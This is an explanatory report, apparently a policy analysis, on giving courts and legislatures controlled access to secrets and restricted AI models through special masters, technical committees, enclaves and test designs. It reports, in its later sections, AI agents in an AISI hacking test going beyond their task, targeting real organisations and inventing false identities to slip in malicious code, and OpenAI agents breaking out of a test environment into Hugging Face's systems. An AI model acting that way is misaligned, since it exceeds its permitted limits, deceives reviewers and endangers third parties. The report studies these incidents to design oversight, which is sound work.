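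The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by late November 2026. On November 25, OpenAI's page about the lawsuit listed several recent court decisions but none on sanctions. The list is not conclusive, because OpenAI has little reason to publicize a defeat. It includes a decision against the publishers, who withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

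### What came from outside the room

On its page, OpenAI accuses the Times of invading users' privacy and of deleting evidence about the newspaper's own use of AI, but it does not accuse anyone of leaking training data or conversations from the sandbox. This is weak evidence that the material stayed contained, because the publishers had not had the larger sets of logs for long.

Some of the publishers' most damaging evidence came from internal messages and sworn testimony from OpenAI and Microsoft, not from a search of the data. The publishers made this evidence public in September 2026. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed under oath that chatbots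 gave people information they would otherwise have visited a website to get. Microsoft said he was describing broad changes in how people find information and that his testimony was consistent with its defense.

The publishers also learned the most about OpenAI's search tools by questioning Monaco, after a year and a half of working in and around the sandbox. Questioning a witness under oath can reveal files that an expert at a laptop would not know to search for, because the witness has to answer when a lawyer asks what else the company has.

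## Special masters and technical committees

In the New York Times case, OpenAI ran the machines, and the publishers had to go to a judge whenever they thought it was obstructing them. A court can instead use a neutral operator, a person or team that handles the secret material and passes on only what the court allows. A special master did this with Michael Cohen's files in a little over three months, while a technical committee worked inside Microsoft for years. Neutral operators can answer a court's question without giving one side's secrets to the other, but they are expensive and everyone has to trust them.

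### How a judge appoints a master

Suppose hackers break into a hospital's computers through a software flaw, and the hospital sues the company that made the software. The company had access to a restricted AI model but never ran it on the product. The hospital says the model would have found the flaw, and the company disagrees. Neither side trusts the other to run the model and find out.

Federal judges appoint masters in civil cases under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A master can perform any duties that both sides consent to. Without that consent, a master can still deal with matters before or after trial that no available judge in the district could handle effectively and in time. A master can also hold hearings and recommend findings on issues that a judge will decide without a jury, but only in exceptional conditions or to work out accounts or complicated damages.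 If a party objects, the judge can't give a master a question that a jury will decide, such as whether a software company was careless.

The judge must notify both sides and hear from them before appointing a master, and either side can suggest candidates. The master can't have a relationship to the parties, their lawyers or the case that would disqualify a judge. An engineer who owned shares in the software company would be ineligible.

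The appointing order must define the master's duties and the limits of her authority. According to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, it must also cover any private communications with the judge or a party, the records she keeps, the standards for reviewing her findings, and her pay. In the hospital's case, the master might need to ask the model's developer about a safeguard without the hospital listening. The hospital would reasonably wonder what else the developer told her, so the judge should decide in advance which private conversations to allow.

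The master's fee comes from the parties or from a fund under the court's control, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States*. ACAN's *Benchbook* (2023), a guide for judges from a professional association of court-appointed neutrals, warns that the government may be exempt under sovereign immunity, which limits what courts can order it to pay. Someone who sued an agency might then have to pay the whole fee.

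The master's findings don't bind the judge. The parties normally have 21 days to object, the same period as under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 53*. The judge then decides the disputed facts and law afresh. With her approval, the parties can agree to a more limited review, and in some cases they can make the master's factual findings final. Procedural rulings, such as the date of a test, normally stand unless the master abused her discretion, according to ACAM's *Federal Rule 53*. Even on fresh review, a judge who can't run the model herself has to work from the master's records, so in the hospital's case the order should require the master to save every prompt and answer, including failed attempts.

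### Michael Cohen's files

On April 9, 2018, FBI agents searched the office and residences of Michael Cohen, who had been President Trump's personal lawyer. They seized more than four million items, according to Newsday. Some were likely to be privileged (confidential communications between lawyer and client), and Cohen wanted a role in deciding which ones. Prosecutors often give this job to a "filter team" of government employees who are not working on the case. The prosecutors in Cohen's case initially opposed a special master, but later told Judge Kimba Wood that they were prepared to withdraw their objection and propose a compromise.

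On April 27 Wood appointed Barbara Jones as special master. Jones had been a federal judge in New York for 17 years. She had also worked as a prosecutor in the office that was investigating Cohen, according to Fordham Law News' *Barbara Jones, Former Federal Judge, Appointed Special Master in Michael Cohen Case*. People with enough experience for this job often have past ties to one side, and the same would probably be true of AI experts, many of whom have worked for developers.

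Lawyers for Cohen, Trump and the Trump Organization marked the items they considered privileged or highly personal, such as family photographs. Jones checked their claims and released to prosecutors the items she thought did not qualify. Her first report covered eight boxes holding 639 items and 12,543 pages. She found 14 of the items at least partly privileged and rejected the claims for three others, according to emptywheel (2018).

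Jones had considered about 13,800 claims and upheld about 7,600, or 55 percent, by the time she finished in August, according to Bloomberg's *Former Judge Finishes Review of Documents Seized From Michael Cohen*. The last batch had 4,808 items, and Courthouse News reported that she found 1,972 of them privileged.

Jones thought prosecutors could see roughly 6,200 items that Cohen and Trump would have withheld, and should not see about 7,600 others that they would have seen if they had read everything. A filter team might have sorted the files equally well, but Cohen would have had to trust the department that was investigating him.

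In June, Wood ruled that anyone who disputed Jones's recommendations had to make their legal arguments in public, though the documents could stay secret. Either Cohen or Trump then withdrew a claim, according to emptywheel. The ruling was a sensible way to discourage weak claims without revealing what was in the files.

Jones's invoices through the end of July came to $1,050,022, or about $76 for each claim she considered. The government paid half, and Cohen, Trump and the Trump Organization paid the rest. emptywheel thought appointing her was right for the sake of the proceeding's legitimacy, but that Trump and Cohen got little else for their money.

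A judge could review Jones's work, but the lawyers for Cohen and Trump were better placed than prosecutors to find her mistakes. The lawyers could read the documents they had marked, while prosecutors had no access to the ones she withheld and would have had trouble showing that she was wrong about any of them.

### Why the Mar-a-Lago review ended

On August 8, 2022, FBI agents searched Mar-a-Lago, former president Donald Trump's home in Florida. They took about 13,000 documents, totaling more than 22,000 pages, and other items. More than 100 of the documents had classification markings. The government had already proposed a filter team, but Trump sued to get a special master.

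On September 5 Judge Aileen Cannon granted his request and barred the government from using any of the documents until the review was over. Ten days later she appointed Raymond Dearie, a federal judge from New York, to conduct the review. The government asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to exempt the classified documents. The court did so on September 21, removing them from Dearie's review and letting investigators use them again. On December 1 it ended the review.

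In *Donald J. Trump v. USA* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that Judge Cannon had no power to hear the case. Trump had not been charged, and he relied on "equitable jurisdiction," an exceptional power to intervene for the sake of fairness. The court applied a four-part test for using that power and found that he met none of its requirements.

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Had the government shown "callous disregard" for his constitutional rights? | No, and nobody argued that it had |
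| Did he need the documents back? | He had not shown that he did |
| Would he suffer irreparable harm without them? | No, because the threat of prosecution is an ordinary burden of being investigated |
| Did he lack another adequate legal remedy? | He had shown no violation that needed a remedy |

Trump's lawyers argued that they needed a master to find out whether the government had violated his rights. The court replied that nearly anyone whose property had been searched could make the same arguments. If it accepted them, suspects could routinely block investigations after a lawful search, and judges would be supervising work that the Constitution gives to the executive branch. Rule 53 did not authorize the appointment either, because it governs how a judge appoints a master in a case she already has the power to hear.

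The review failed because there was no valid case in which Dearie could serve. The court did not criticize his work or suggest that a master could not sort such documents. In the Cohen investigation, prosecutors had dropped their objection, so the appeals courts did not have to consider a similar challenge. A person who wanted a master to test a restricted AI model would also need a lawsuit that the court had power to hear. A congressional committee could not use Rule 53 for its own hearings, though Congress could create a similar position by law.

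### Microsoft's technical committee

A court order that governs a company for years requires continuing oversight, not just a single review of its files. In 2002 Microsoft settled an antitrust case brought by the US government and a group of states. It agreed, among other things, to let other companies use the communication rules that connected Windows computers to Microsoft's servers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) created a committee of three software experts to monitor the company. A later judgment against Google, described below, used a similar design.

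| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Selection | The plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one each, and those two choose another | The US government, a group of states and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three choose two more |
| Normal ban on working for the company or its competitors | One year before and two years after serving | Six months before and one year after |
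| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Use of findings to enforce the judgment in court | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |

In both cases, the court formally appoints the members, and a party can object to the other side's choice only if the person doesn't meet the eligibility rules. According to Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, the government proposed the first two members of the Microsoft committee nine days after the judgment, and another was nominated in January 2003.

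Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office on its campus in Redmond, Washington. The members could interview employees, copy documents and enter any building that employees could enter. They could also "study, interrogate and interact with" the source code, which gave them far more freedom than an expert has when reading a competitor's code in a locked room. In return, they had to sign confidentiality agreements. They could share what they learned only with Microsoft, the plaintiffs and the court, and could not make public statements about their work.

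By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people, according to Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*. The group tested Windows Vista and a new version of Internet Explorer before release, and installed software in Microsoft's data centers to monitor network traffic.

Much of their work was checking the documentation that Microsoft wrote for other companies. Microsoft expected to finish the documentation in nine months, but deadlines kept moving until 2011. The company had never systematically documented the technology, and some of the engineers who understood it had left. Its staff on the program grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008, partly because of enforcement in Europe. The committee had to work out how parts of the system behaved, and it wrote some of the documentation itself.

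The committee also met regularly with the judge, so she had technical advice from people whom Microsoft had not chosen on its own and did not have to rely on the company's engineers. The judgment described the required disclosure in general terms, but a judge could not easily tell whether thousands of pages were complete enough for a rival's programmer to use. The committee logged specific errors and omissions and set goals for fixing them, such as seven days for a high-priority problem and 17 days for a medium one.

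Arnao and colleagues regard the committee as a success, but some of them work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company, which could benefit from strict oversight of Google. Their evidence that the committee found and fixed technical problems is still strong, because it includes details from reports filed with the court. Their evidence that the judgment restored competition is weaker, since good documentation does not guarantee that anyone will build a successful rival product.

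The ban on using the committee's findings in court may have made Microsoft's employees more willing to talk. It also meant that if the committee found a violation, the plaintiffs would have had to prove it with other evidence.

### Google's technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He later ordered the company to share some search data with approved competitors and supply them with search results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in December 2025, lasts six years and creates a committee to help enforce these duties. Its members need expertise in some combination of software, AI, economics, data privacy and other fields.

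The committee can examine and interact with Google's algorithms as well as its source code. Interacting with an algorithm is closer to using a restricted AI model than reading a document is, but the committee can use this access only to carry out its duties under the judgment. It couldn't test Google's AI for hacking ability just because a member of Congress asked.

The committee also handles secrets belonging to Google's competitors. A company that wants the search data must show that it can keep the data safe and has a plan to compete, so it may have to reveal its security arrangements and business strategy. *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data* (Koenig 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mehta agreed with the Justice Department that Google could not see everything these companies gave the committee. If Google had run the application process, it could have learned its rivals'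 plans.

Both sides have appealed Mehta's decisions, and the committee has started work in the meantime. Mehta approved its first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, in January, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). In June, *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) reported that the committee was still being formed. The case was before the D.C. Circuit in August, according to Koenig's *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* (2026). A reversal could end the committee's work.

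In November the committee advised Mehta that Google could supply search results to companies that make generative AI while preventing them from using the results for "grounding," which means basing an AI model's answers on material retrieved for it (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Mehta might otherwise have had to choose between the views of Google's engineers and those of engineers at companies that wanted its results.

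The committee sends its main reports to the plaintiffs, who include the US Justice Department. The plaintiffs also approve its staff and expenses, and they file the regular status reports to Mehta with the committee's input. This arrangement suits a case where the government is enforcing a judgment against a company. It would be a poor way to check an executive agency that used the company's AI, because the executive branch would get the findings first. The judgment doesn't list Congress among those who may receive the committee's confidential information.

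Another federal judge has since ordered a similar committee for Google's advertising technology. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), Judge Leonie Brinkema declined on September 2, 2026, to make Google sell its ad exchange and instead imposed rules on its conduct, which a compliance monitor and a technical committee will oversee for six years.

### What a neutral operator protects and costs

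A special master who runs the model would do more than the Delaware escrow agents, who only keep the computer, and would be neutral, unlike a British special advocate, who argues for one side. In the hospital's case, she could run the restricted model on the old software 20 times, report that it found the flaw in nine attempts, and keep the working attack under seal. The hospital would get its answer without receiving code that could be used to attack other hospitals, and the judge would not have to choose between two paid experts.

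The result would depend heavily on her skill, though. If she wrote poor prompts, the model might miss a flaw it could have found, and her report would look like evidence for the software company. The hospital could object, but it couldn't repeat the test without access to the model. The judge could let experts from both sides propose prompts, or have two people run the test separately. A committee chosen partly by each side also protects against one person's mistakes, but it costs more.

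The wording of the appointing order can also be a problem. Jones had to decide which of Cohen's files prosecutors could read, not whether the files showed fraud. That limit suited a privilege review, but the findings of an investigation often raise new questions. If the model missed the flaw the hackers used but found a worse one, the hospital might have to ask the judge to expand the master's task. The Microsoft committee had broader powers and took on more work as it found problems, but its staff also grew.

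A million-dollar bill may be tolerable in an investigation of a president's lawyer, but it could exceed the value of the hospital's claim. Making the company pay helps a poorer opponent, though it gives the company a reason to dispute every invoice. The Google judgment addresses this by requiring Google, if it challenges a fee, to put the disputed money in escrow and prove that the fee is unreasonable. Google normally also has to pay the committee's costs of defending the fee, even if Google wins.

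A neutral operator also needs the company's cooperation. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments in a dispute with news publishers. Arnao and colleagues point out that the violations included failing to cooperate with the monitor appointed to oversee those commitments. A fine can punish a company for withholding information, but only after the monitor has had to work without it.

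## Which controls work when the thing shared is a capability

A committee aide using a restricted AI model could follow most of the rules that apply to an aide reading a secret report, such as getting a clearance, working in a controlled room and leaving a record of what she did. But the same rule may prevent different harms in the two cases. Cutting off access works much better for a model than for a document, while limits on copying work less well. Vetting the aide doesn't stop an AI agent from going beyond her instructions.

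### The controls compared

| Control | Harm it prevents with a document | Does it still work with a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | An untrustworthy reader leaks the secret | Partly. It screens out disloyal users, but not people who steal or borrow their accounts |
| Need to know | A trusted reader learns secrets unrelated to her job | Only if it limits tasks as well as people, because one model can do many unrelated things |
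| Isolated room | A reader carries the document out or sends it to someone | Yes. It also stops the model from acting on outside systems, but keeps out useful data |
| Copying limits | A leak puts the whole document into circulation | Partly. They protect the model's files, but one copied answer may be enough to do harm |
| Output review | Secrets leave the room in notes or reports | Yes, but the reviewer must recognize new dangers as well as known secrets |
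| Records of use | Nobody can tell who leaked | Yes, and in more detail, but the record also reveals more about the overseer's work |
| Penalties | A reader decides that leaking is worth the risk | Yes for users, but not for an AI agent acting on its own |
| Withdrawal | A reader who broke the rules sees more secrets | Yes, and better. She loses the capability at once, though she keeps the answers she already has |

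Vetting helps only if the person using the model is the one who was vetted. A guard at a reading room can compare a face with a badge, but a remote server may receive only a password. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists credential sharing and spoofing among the obstacles to giving approved researchers extra access. It also warns that checking people's identities is easier than checking their intentions. Restricting accounts to computers inside a guarded room would solve much of the identity problem.

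The need-to-know rule has to change more. A file on shipbuilding contains only information about shipbuilding, but someone given an AI account to test a payroll system could also use it to write an attack on a power grid. External evaluators sometimes get a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. An overseer's permission should therefore name the target and the kind of work, as well as the user.

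### Access can end, but knowledge stays

If the House revokes an aide's clearance, she can't open another file, but she still knows the informant's name she read last week. If a developer closes her model account, however, she immediately loses the ability to find new software flaws with the model. This makes withdrawing access one of the strongest controls on a model, provided that the model runs on a server someone can switch off. It would be weaker for a copy on a disconnected computer, because someone would have to retrieve it in person.

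Access can also end automatically. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that disable themselves, like those auditors use in some other industries. But ending access too early can limit what evaluators find. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that little time, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

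A model's earlier answers can still do harm after the user's account is closed. Attack code that a model wrote in March will still work in June if nobody has repaired the flaw it exploits. The user's saved answers therefore need the same protection as a secret document, and repairing the flaw is the closest thing to taking the knowledge back.

### Checking requests one at a time

Software can check each request to a model before the model answers, whereas an agency sharing a report usually has to decide what to remove before an aide reads it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, proposes letting only authorized researchers request things like attack code, and monitoring them for stolen credentials and abuse. A committee's account could be narrower, allowing only attacks on one test machine.

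Checking each request separately will miss some misuse. A user could ask which programs run on a server, then ask what an error message means, and then request a short script. Each request may look harmless, but together they could amount to an attack, so the reviewer needs to see the whole session.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers ask questions about private systems. A researcher proposes a question, the system's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In a trial with the video site Dailymotion, researchers wrote their code using mock data and explained what they wanted to measure. The company reviewed the code, which gave it a detailed view of the investigation, and then let the code run on the real data. The researchers found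 that Dailymotion's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

This kept Dailymotion's data private, but the company knew exactly what the researchers were looking for and could have refused their request. In OpenMined's deployments up to that point, the owner could reject any question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for secure testing protect the model's owner but leave the evaluator's tests exposed. An owner that knows the tests can train a model to pass them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend test environments that prevent the audited company from watching or influencing the tests.

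A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even its operator cannot read it, could protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested one. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions, and neither could see the other's input. The enclave then issued certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was set up.

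However, the trial was a rehearsal using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public questions. Anthropic could also read the code that fed the questions to the model. Beers and Toner thought the basic research problems were solved but the largest models would need significant engineering work. A year later, Brundage and colleagues noted that tests of this software had used only small systems that were not in commercial use. An overseer should not yet count on an enclave for a model like Mythos.

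*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a sealed virtual machine. Outsiders can verify which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved. A legislative committee could use such a service to keep its questions from the model's owner. The owner then couldn't check the questions for misuse, so someone else would have to.

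### A short answer can be dangerous

A page limit like the ones Apple proposed for source code would do little to prevent the harm that a short model output can cause. One leaked page of a 500-page report usually reveals only part of its secrets, but a model's most dangerous answer may be just a few dozen lines that let a stranger into a hospital's network. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model's outputs can be sensitive in fields such as nuclear technology.

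Limits on query volume are more useful against someone trying to imitate a model by training another on its answers. House committee staff discussed this danger with developers in April 2026. According to A News, the discussions referred to a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese efforts to copy American models this way. A few hundred answers from a committee's test would probably be of little use for such training, but unlimited automated queries from a stolen account could produce enough to be useful.

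A reviewer can check notes from a classified file against the file itself, but a model's answers may contain an attack that nobody has seen before, so their reviewer needs enough technical skill to recognize it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends "trusted research environments" for hazardous biological data used to train AI. Researchers work inside a system with strict controls on what enters and leaves, and an independent person or team checks their results. A committee could use a similar system, in which the reviewer removes working attack code but leaves the finding that the attack succeeded.

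The answers can also take a form too simple to hold much dangerous detail. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside sealed hardware with someone's private data. An outsider may ask the auditor a limited number of true-or-false questions but never sees the data. Rowstron demonstrated this on 21 computer science papers with published code, asking questions such as whether the code implemented the system described in the paper.

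Twenty true-or-false answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, which is enough to work out a six-digit passcode but not to convey a long attack program. Limiting the number of answers therefore helps, but someone also has to check the questions.

Output review can also be used to suppress criticism. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company can ask METR to remove information from its reports only if it falls into narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly explain what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. The same rule could work for a committee's report, with attack instructions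 added to the categories that can be removed.

### What isolation prevents and costs

A room without phones or internet access keeps the information in a document from getting out. If the room holds a model that can operate computers, it also confines the model's actions. A model that attacks the wrong target in an isolated laboratory can damage only the laboratory's own machines.

Isolation also keeps out information the model needs. A model attacking a copy of an agency's computer system might have to download a tool, read the manual for an old database or look up recently reported flaws. If it can't, it may fail where an ordinary criminal with an internet connection would succeed, making the agency look safer than it is. Some claims are impossible to test in isolation, such as whether the agency's employees would fall for a fake email.

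The host can copy manuals, tools and lists of known flaws into the room before the test. It could also allow downloads only from a few approved sites. Users will sometimes discover during the test that something is missing, so they need a quick way to ask for it. This setup is slower than open internet access, but much safer with a model that can attack computers.

### When the user is loyal and the agent is not careful

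An honest and competent person may give an AI agent a task, yet the agent may still do something she did not ask for.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

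Nine of the 10 runs were by Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all, a rate of about 21 percent. That rate may not apply to other tests. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, and AISI could not be sure whether the agents thought they were in a fictional exercise. But agents also went beyond their limits in some runs where the instructions were correct.

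Better background checks would not have helped, because no disloyal employee was involved. The threat of punishment would not have helped either, because nobody at AISI had ordered the actions. Withdrawal did work, because AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but by then the behavior had been going on for up to three days.

AISI had allowed open internet access for earlier, less capable models and did not reconsider soon enough. It is now tightening its network controls and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It also plans to check more carefully that each task can be completed as intended. A legislature or court would need all of these measures and would probably have less experience using them than AISI.

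### How much access a test needs

An overseer may be able to make up for less access of one kind with more of another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small AI programs as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor was. Auditors with the least access saw only the model's final answers, while those with the most also saw the numbers the model calculates internally to produce them.

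The best mix depended on what the auditor wanted to find out:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger auditing program helped more than seeing inside the model.
- To detect a developer passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the inside was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, a first look inside helped a great deal, but seeing more added little.

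The fairness and substitution tests used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and none of the tests involved hacking. The results are still useful to a committee negotiating with a developer that won't open up its model. The committee could ask for more queries instead if it wants to know how often something happens, but more queries may not help if it suspects the developer of reporting false answers.

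A committee worried about a substituted model could also rely on the method in *IMMACULATE* (2026). The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model in advance, much like the checksums in Delaware's source code rules, and saves a small amount of data while producing each answer. A user can later demand a mathematical proof based on that data. The fingerprint would not show that the developer had committed to the right model, so the committee would still need to establish which version the public or the agency had used.

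A recent investigation had many of these limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Even on site, they did not have the means to rerun what had happened.

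### A committee tests a security claim

At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, according to *Too hot to handle* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze News. The article also cited an unnamed official who told the Associated Press, more modestly, that the model had identified weaknesses in secure government systems during a test. A senator could not tell from these statements how many systems were at risk or whether anyone had fixed them.

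Suppose an agency then tells a committee that it has repaired its personnel system, and that nobody without a password can reach the records. The committee arranges a test on a copy with these terms:

- **Users:** two security specialists from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and one technical aide from each party. All four have clearances.
- **Task:** 20 separate attempts by the model, of up to eight hours each, to open a marked record without a password.
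- **Host:** the GAO, in its own laboratory. The copy has the agency's software and settings but invented employee records. The laboratory's only outside connection is to the restricted model.
- **Permitted outputs:** the number of successful attempts, how long they took, and the general type and seriousness of each weakness. Working attack instructions go only to the agency's repair team.
- **End date:** 20 business days after the copy is ready, when the accounts close automatically. The committee may reopen them for five days to test any repairs.

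One confirmed break-in would disprove the agency's claim, at least for the copy, while 20 failed attempts would be weaker evidence in its favor. If the attempts were independent and each had a 14 percent chance of success, all 20 would fail about 5 percent of the time. The committee could reasonably report that the model had not broken in, but not that the system was secure.

The copy also differs from the real system. Agency staff might notice a real attack and stop it before it reached the records. But an employee might also have left a password in an old email that the copy does not contain. Before the test, the GAO should compare a sample of the copy's settings with the live system's, so the agency can't supply a better-protected copy.

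A GAO specialist should watch each attempt and be able to stop it immediately. The instructions should limit the model to attacking the copy, but the network has to enforce that limit too. Otherwise the committee would be relying on the model to follow its instructions, as AISI did.

### A judge appoints an expert

Suppose a city sues the company that wrote its traffic-light software. The city says one passage of code is a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to take control, while the company says it is an old testing feature that no outsider can reach. The judge appoints an expert to examine the passage with a restricted model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws.

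- **Users:** the expert and one assistant. Each side can propose tests in writing but can't use the model.
- **Task:** to find out whether someone without a password could use the disputed passage to change a traffic signal, in the version the city installed.
- **Host:** an independent escrow agent that both sides accept.
- **Permitted outputs:** answers to three questions agreed in advance, with a short explanation and the number of attempts. The questions are whether an outsider can reach the passage, whether it requires a password and whether it can change a signal. Any working attack stays with the escrow agent under seal.
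- **End date:** 30 days after the computer is ready. The judge can reopen the account for one week if a party shows that the expert missed an important test.

Much of this comes from the District of Delaware's standard for source code, which already requires a tool for comparing files. That tool would help the expert confirm that she has the city's version. If the judge also orders the tools for rebuilding the program, the expert can run it.

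But the code would normally stay on a stand-alone computer, and an expert who pastes a passage into a prompt copies it to wherever the model runs. The judge would have to authorize a connection to the model or have the model's developer install a copy with the escrow agent. The software company might object strongly to a connection if the developer also sells programming tools. A sealed service that kept the code from the developer could meet that objection, if such a service existed for that model.

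The expert should test any flaw the model reports by having the model use it to change a simulated traffic signal in the running program, because reported flaws can turn out to be harmless. If the test succeeds, she can answer the three questions with some confidence. She still won't know whether a programmer left the opening on purpose or by mistake, because the same code could result from either. Lawyers would have to investigate that through emails and testimony.

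### How many users

A legislature could spread access evenly by giving it to every member's office. According to the Congressional Research Service, a representative's office can have at most two cleared staff, and a senator's at most two or three. With two users in each of Congress's 535 offices, there would be 1,070 users. A smaller program might give accounts to two specialists on each of 20 committees, one from each party, or 40 people in total.

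Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a compromise, meaning that someone steals the account or the user abuses it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year (1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* users) is about 66 percent for 1,070 users and 4 percent for 40. The rate is illustrative, since nobody has published a measured rate for congressional users of restricted AI. The table also shows results for rates ten times lower and higher.

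| Assumed yearly rate per user | 1,070 users | 40 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 33% |

The smaller group is safer at every rate, but it might attract more attention from spies. If the large group's compromise rate is 1 in 1,000, each of the 40 people in the smaller group would have to be about 26 times as likely to be compromised for the two groups to be equally risky. That seems unlikely if the 40 have better training and work only in guarded rooms.

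The risks may not be independent. If all the accounts use the same login system, one flaw could expose every user at once. That would do more damage with 1,070 accounts than with 40, but the formula reflects only whether there is at least one compromise.

An end date reduces the risk further. The committee's test needs four users for about four weeks. At the 1 in 1,000 yearly rate, the chance of a compromise during the test is about 1 in 3,300. Opening accounts for particular tests is much safer than keeping them open all year, but the committee has to wait for a new account whenever it has a new question.

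A small group has drawbacks too. After Anthropic gave the six METR researchers access, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, but the workload is a real problem. Forty users would also have to choose which questions from the 535 members of Congress to answer.

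More users can also make deliberate abuse harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because large groups have trouble keeping a shared secret. That is a good reason to have users from both parties work on the same test and see each other's work, which may be safer than having them work alone.

These figures exclude the risk from the agents themselves, which depends on how many times they run. If AISI's rate of 10 in 122 applied to the committee's 20 attempts, and the attempts were independent, there would be about an 82 percent chance that at least one agent would exceed its task. The committee's real risk could be very different, because AISI's agents had open internet access and some reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. But cutting the number of users from four to one would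 not lower this risk if the model still made 20 attempts.

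## Who controls the overseers' access

In both of the tests just described, someone other than the party being examined ran the computer. Real overseers have often lacked that advantage. Congress in particular has depended on the executive branch for permission to see secrets, and sometimes for a place to read them, with no judge to settle disputes. Congress could become just as dependent on others for access to restricted AI, because developers and the executive branch now decide who may use it.

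### Four powers

The table shows who could admit users, host their work, see what they did and withdraw their access. It also includes Anthropic's 2026 terms for restricted models as a comparison.

| Arrangement | Admits users | Hosts | Can see the work | Can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for congressional staff | Congress nominates, the executive branch approves | Congress or the agency | The host | The executive branch or the aide's employer |
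| CIA review room | The committee, from cleared staff | CIA | CIA | CIA |
| Epstein files room | Justice Department | Justice Department | Justice Department | Justice Department |
| Classified evidence in court | The executive branch clears lawyers | A secure government facility | At Guantánamo, a separate review team | The executive branch, though a judge may penalize it |
| Source code in lawsuits | Each side picks experts, a judge settles objections | The owner's lawyers or an escrow agent | In California, the owner may watch for copying | The judge |
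| *New York Times* v. OpenAI | The publishers, under court orders | OpenAI and Microsoft | Unclear, but the companies run the machines | The judge |
| Special master | The judge | The master | The judge, through reports | The judge |
| Restricted Anthropic models | Anthropic, sometimes with the government | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or the government |

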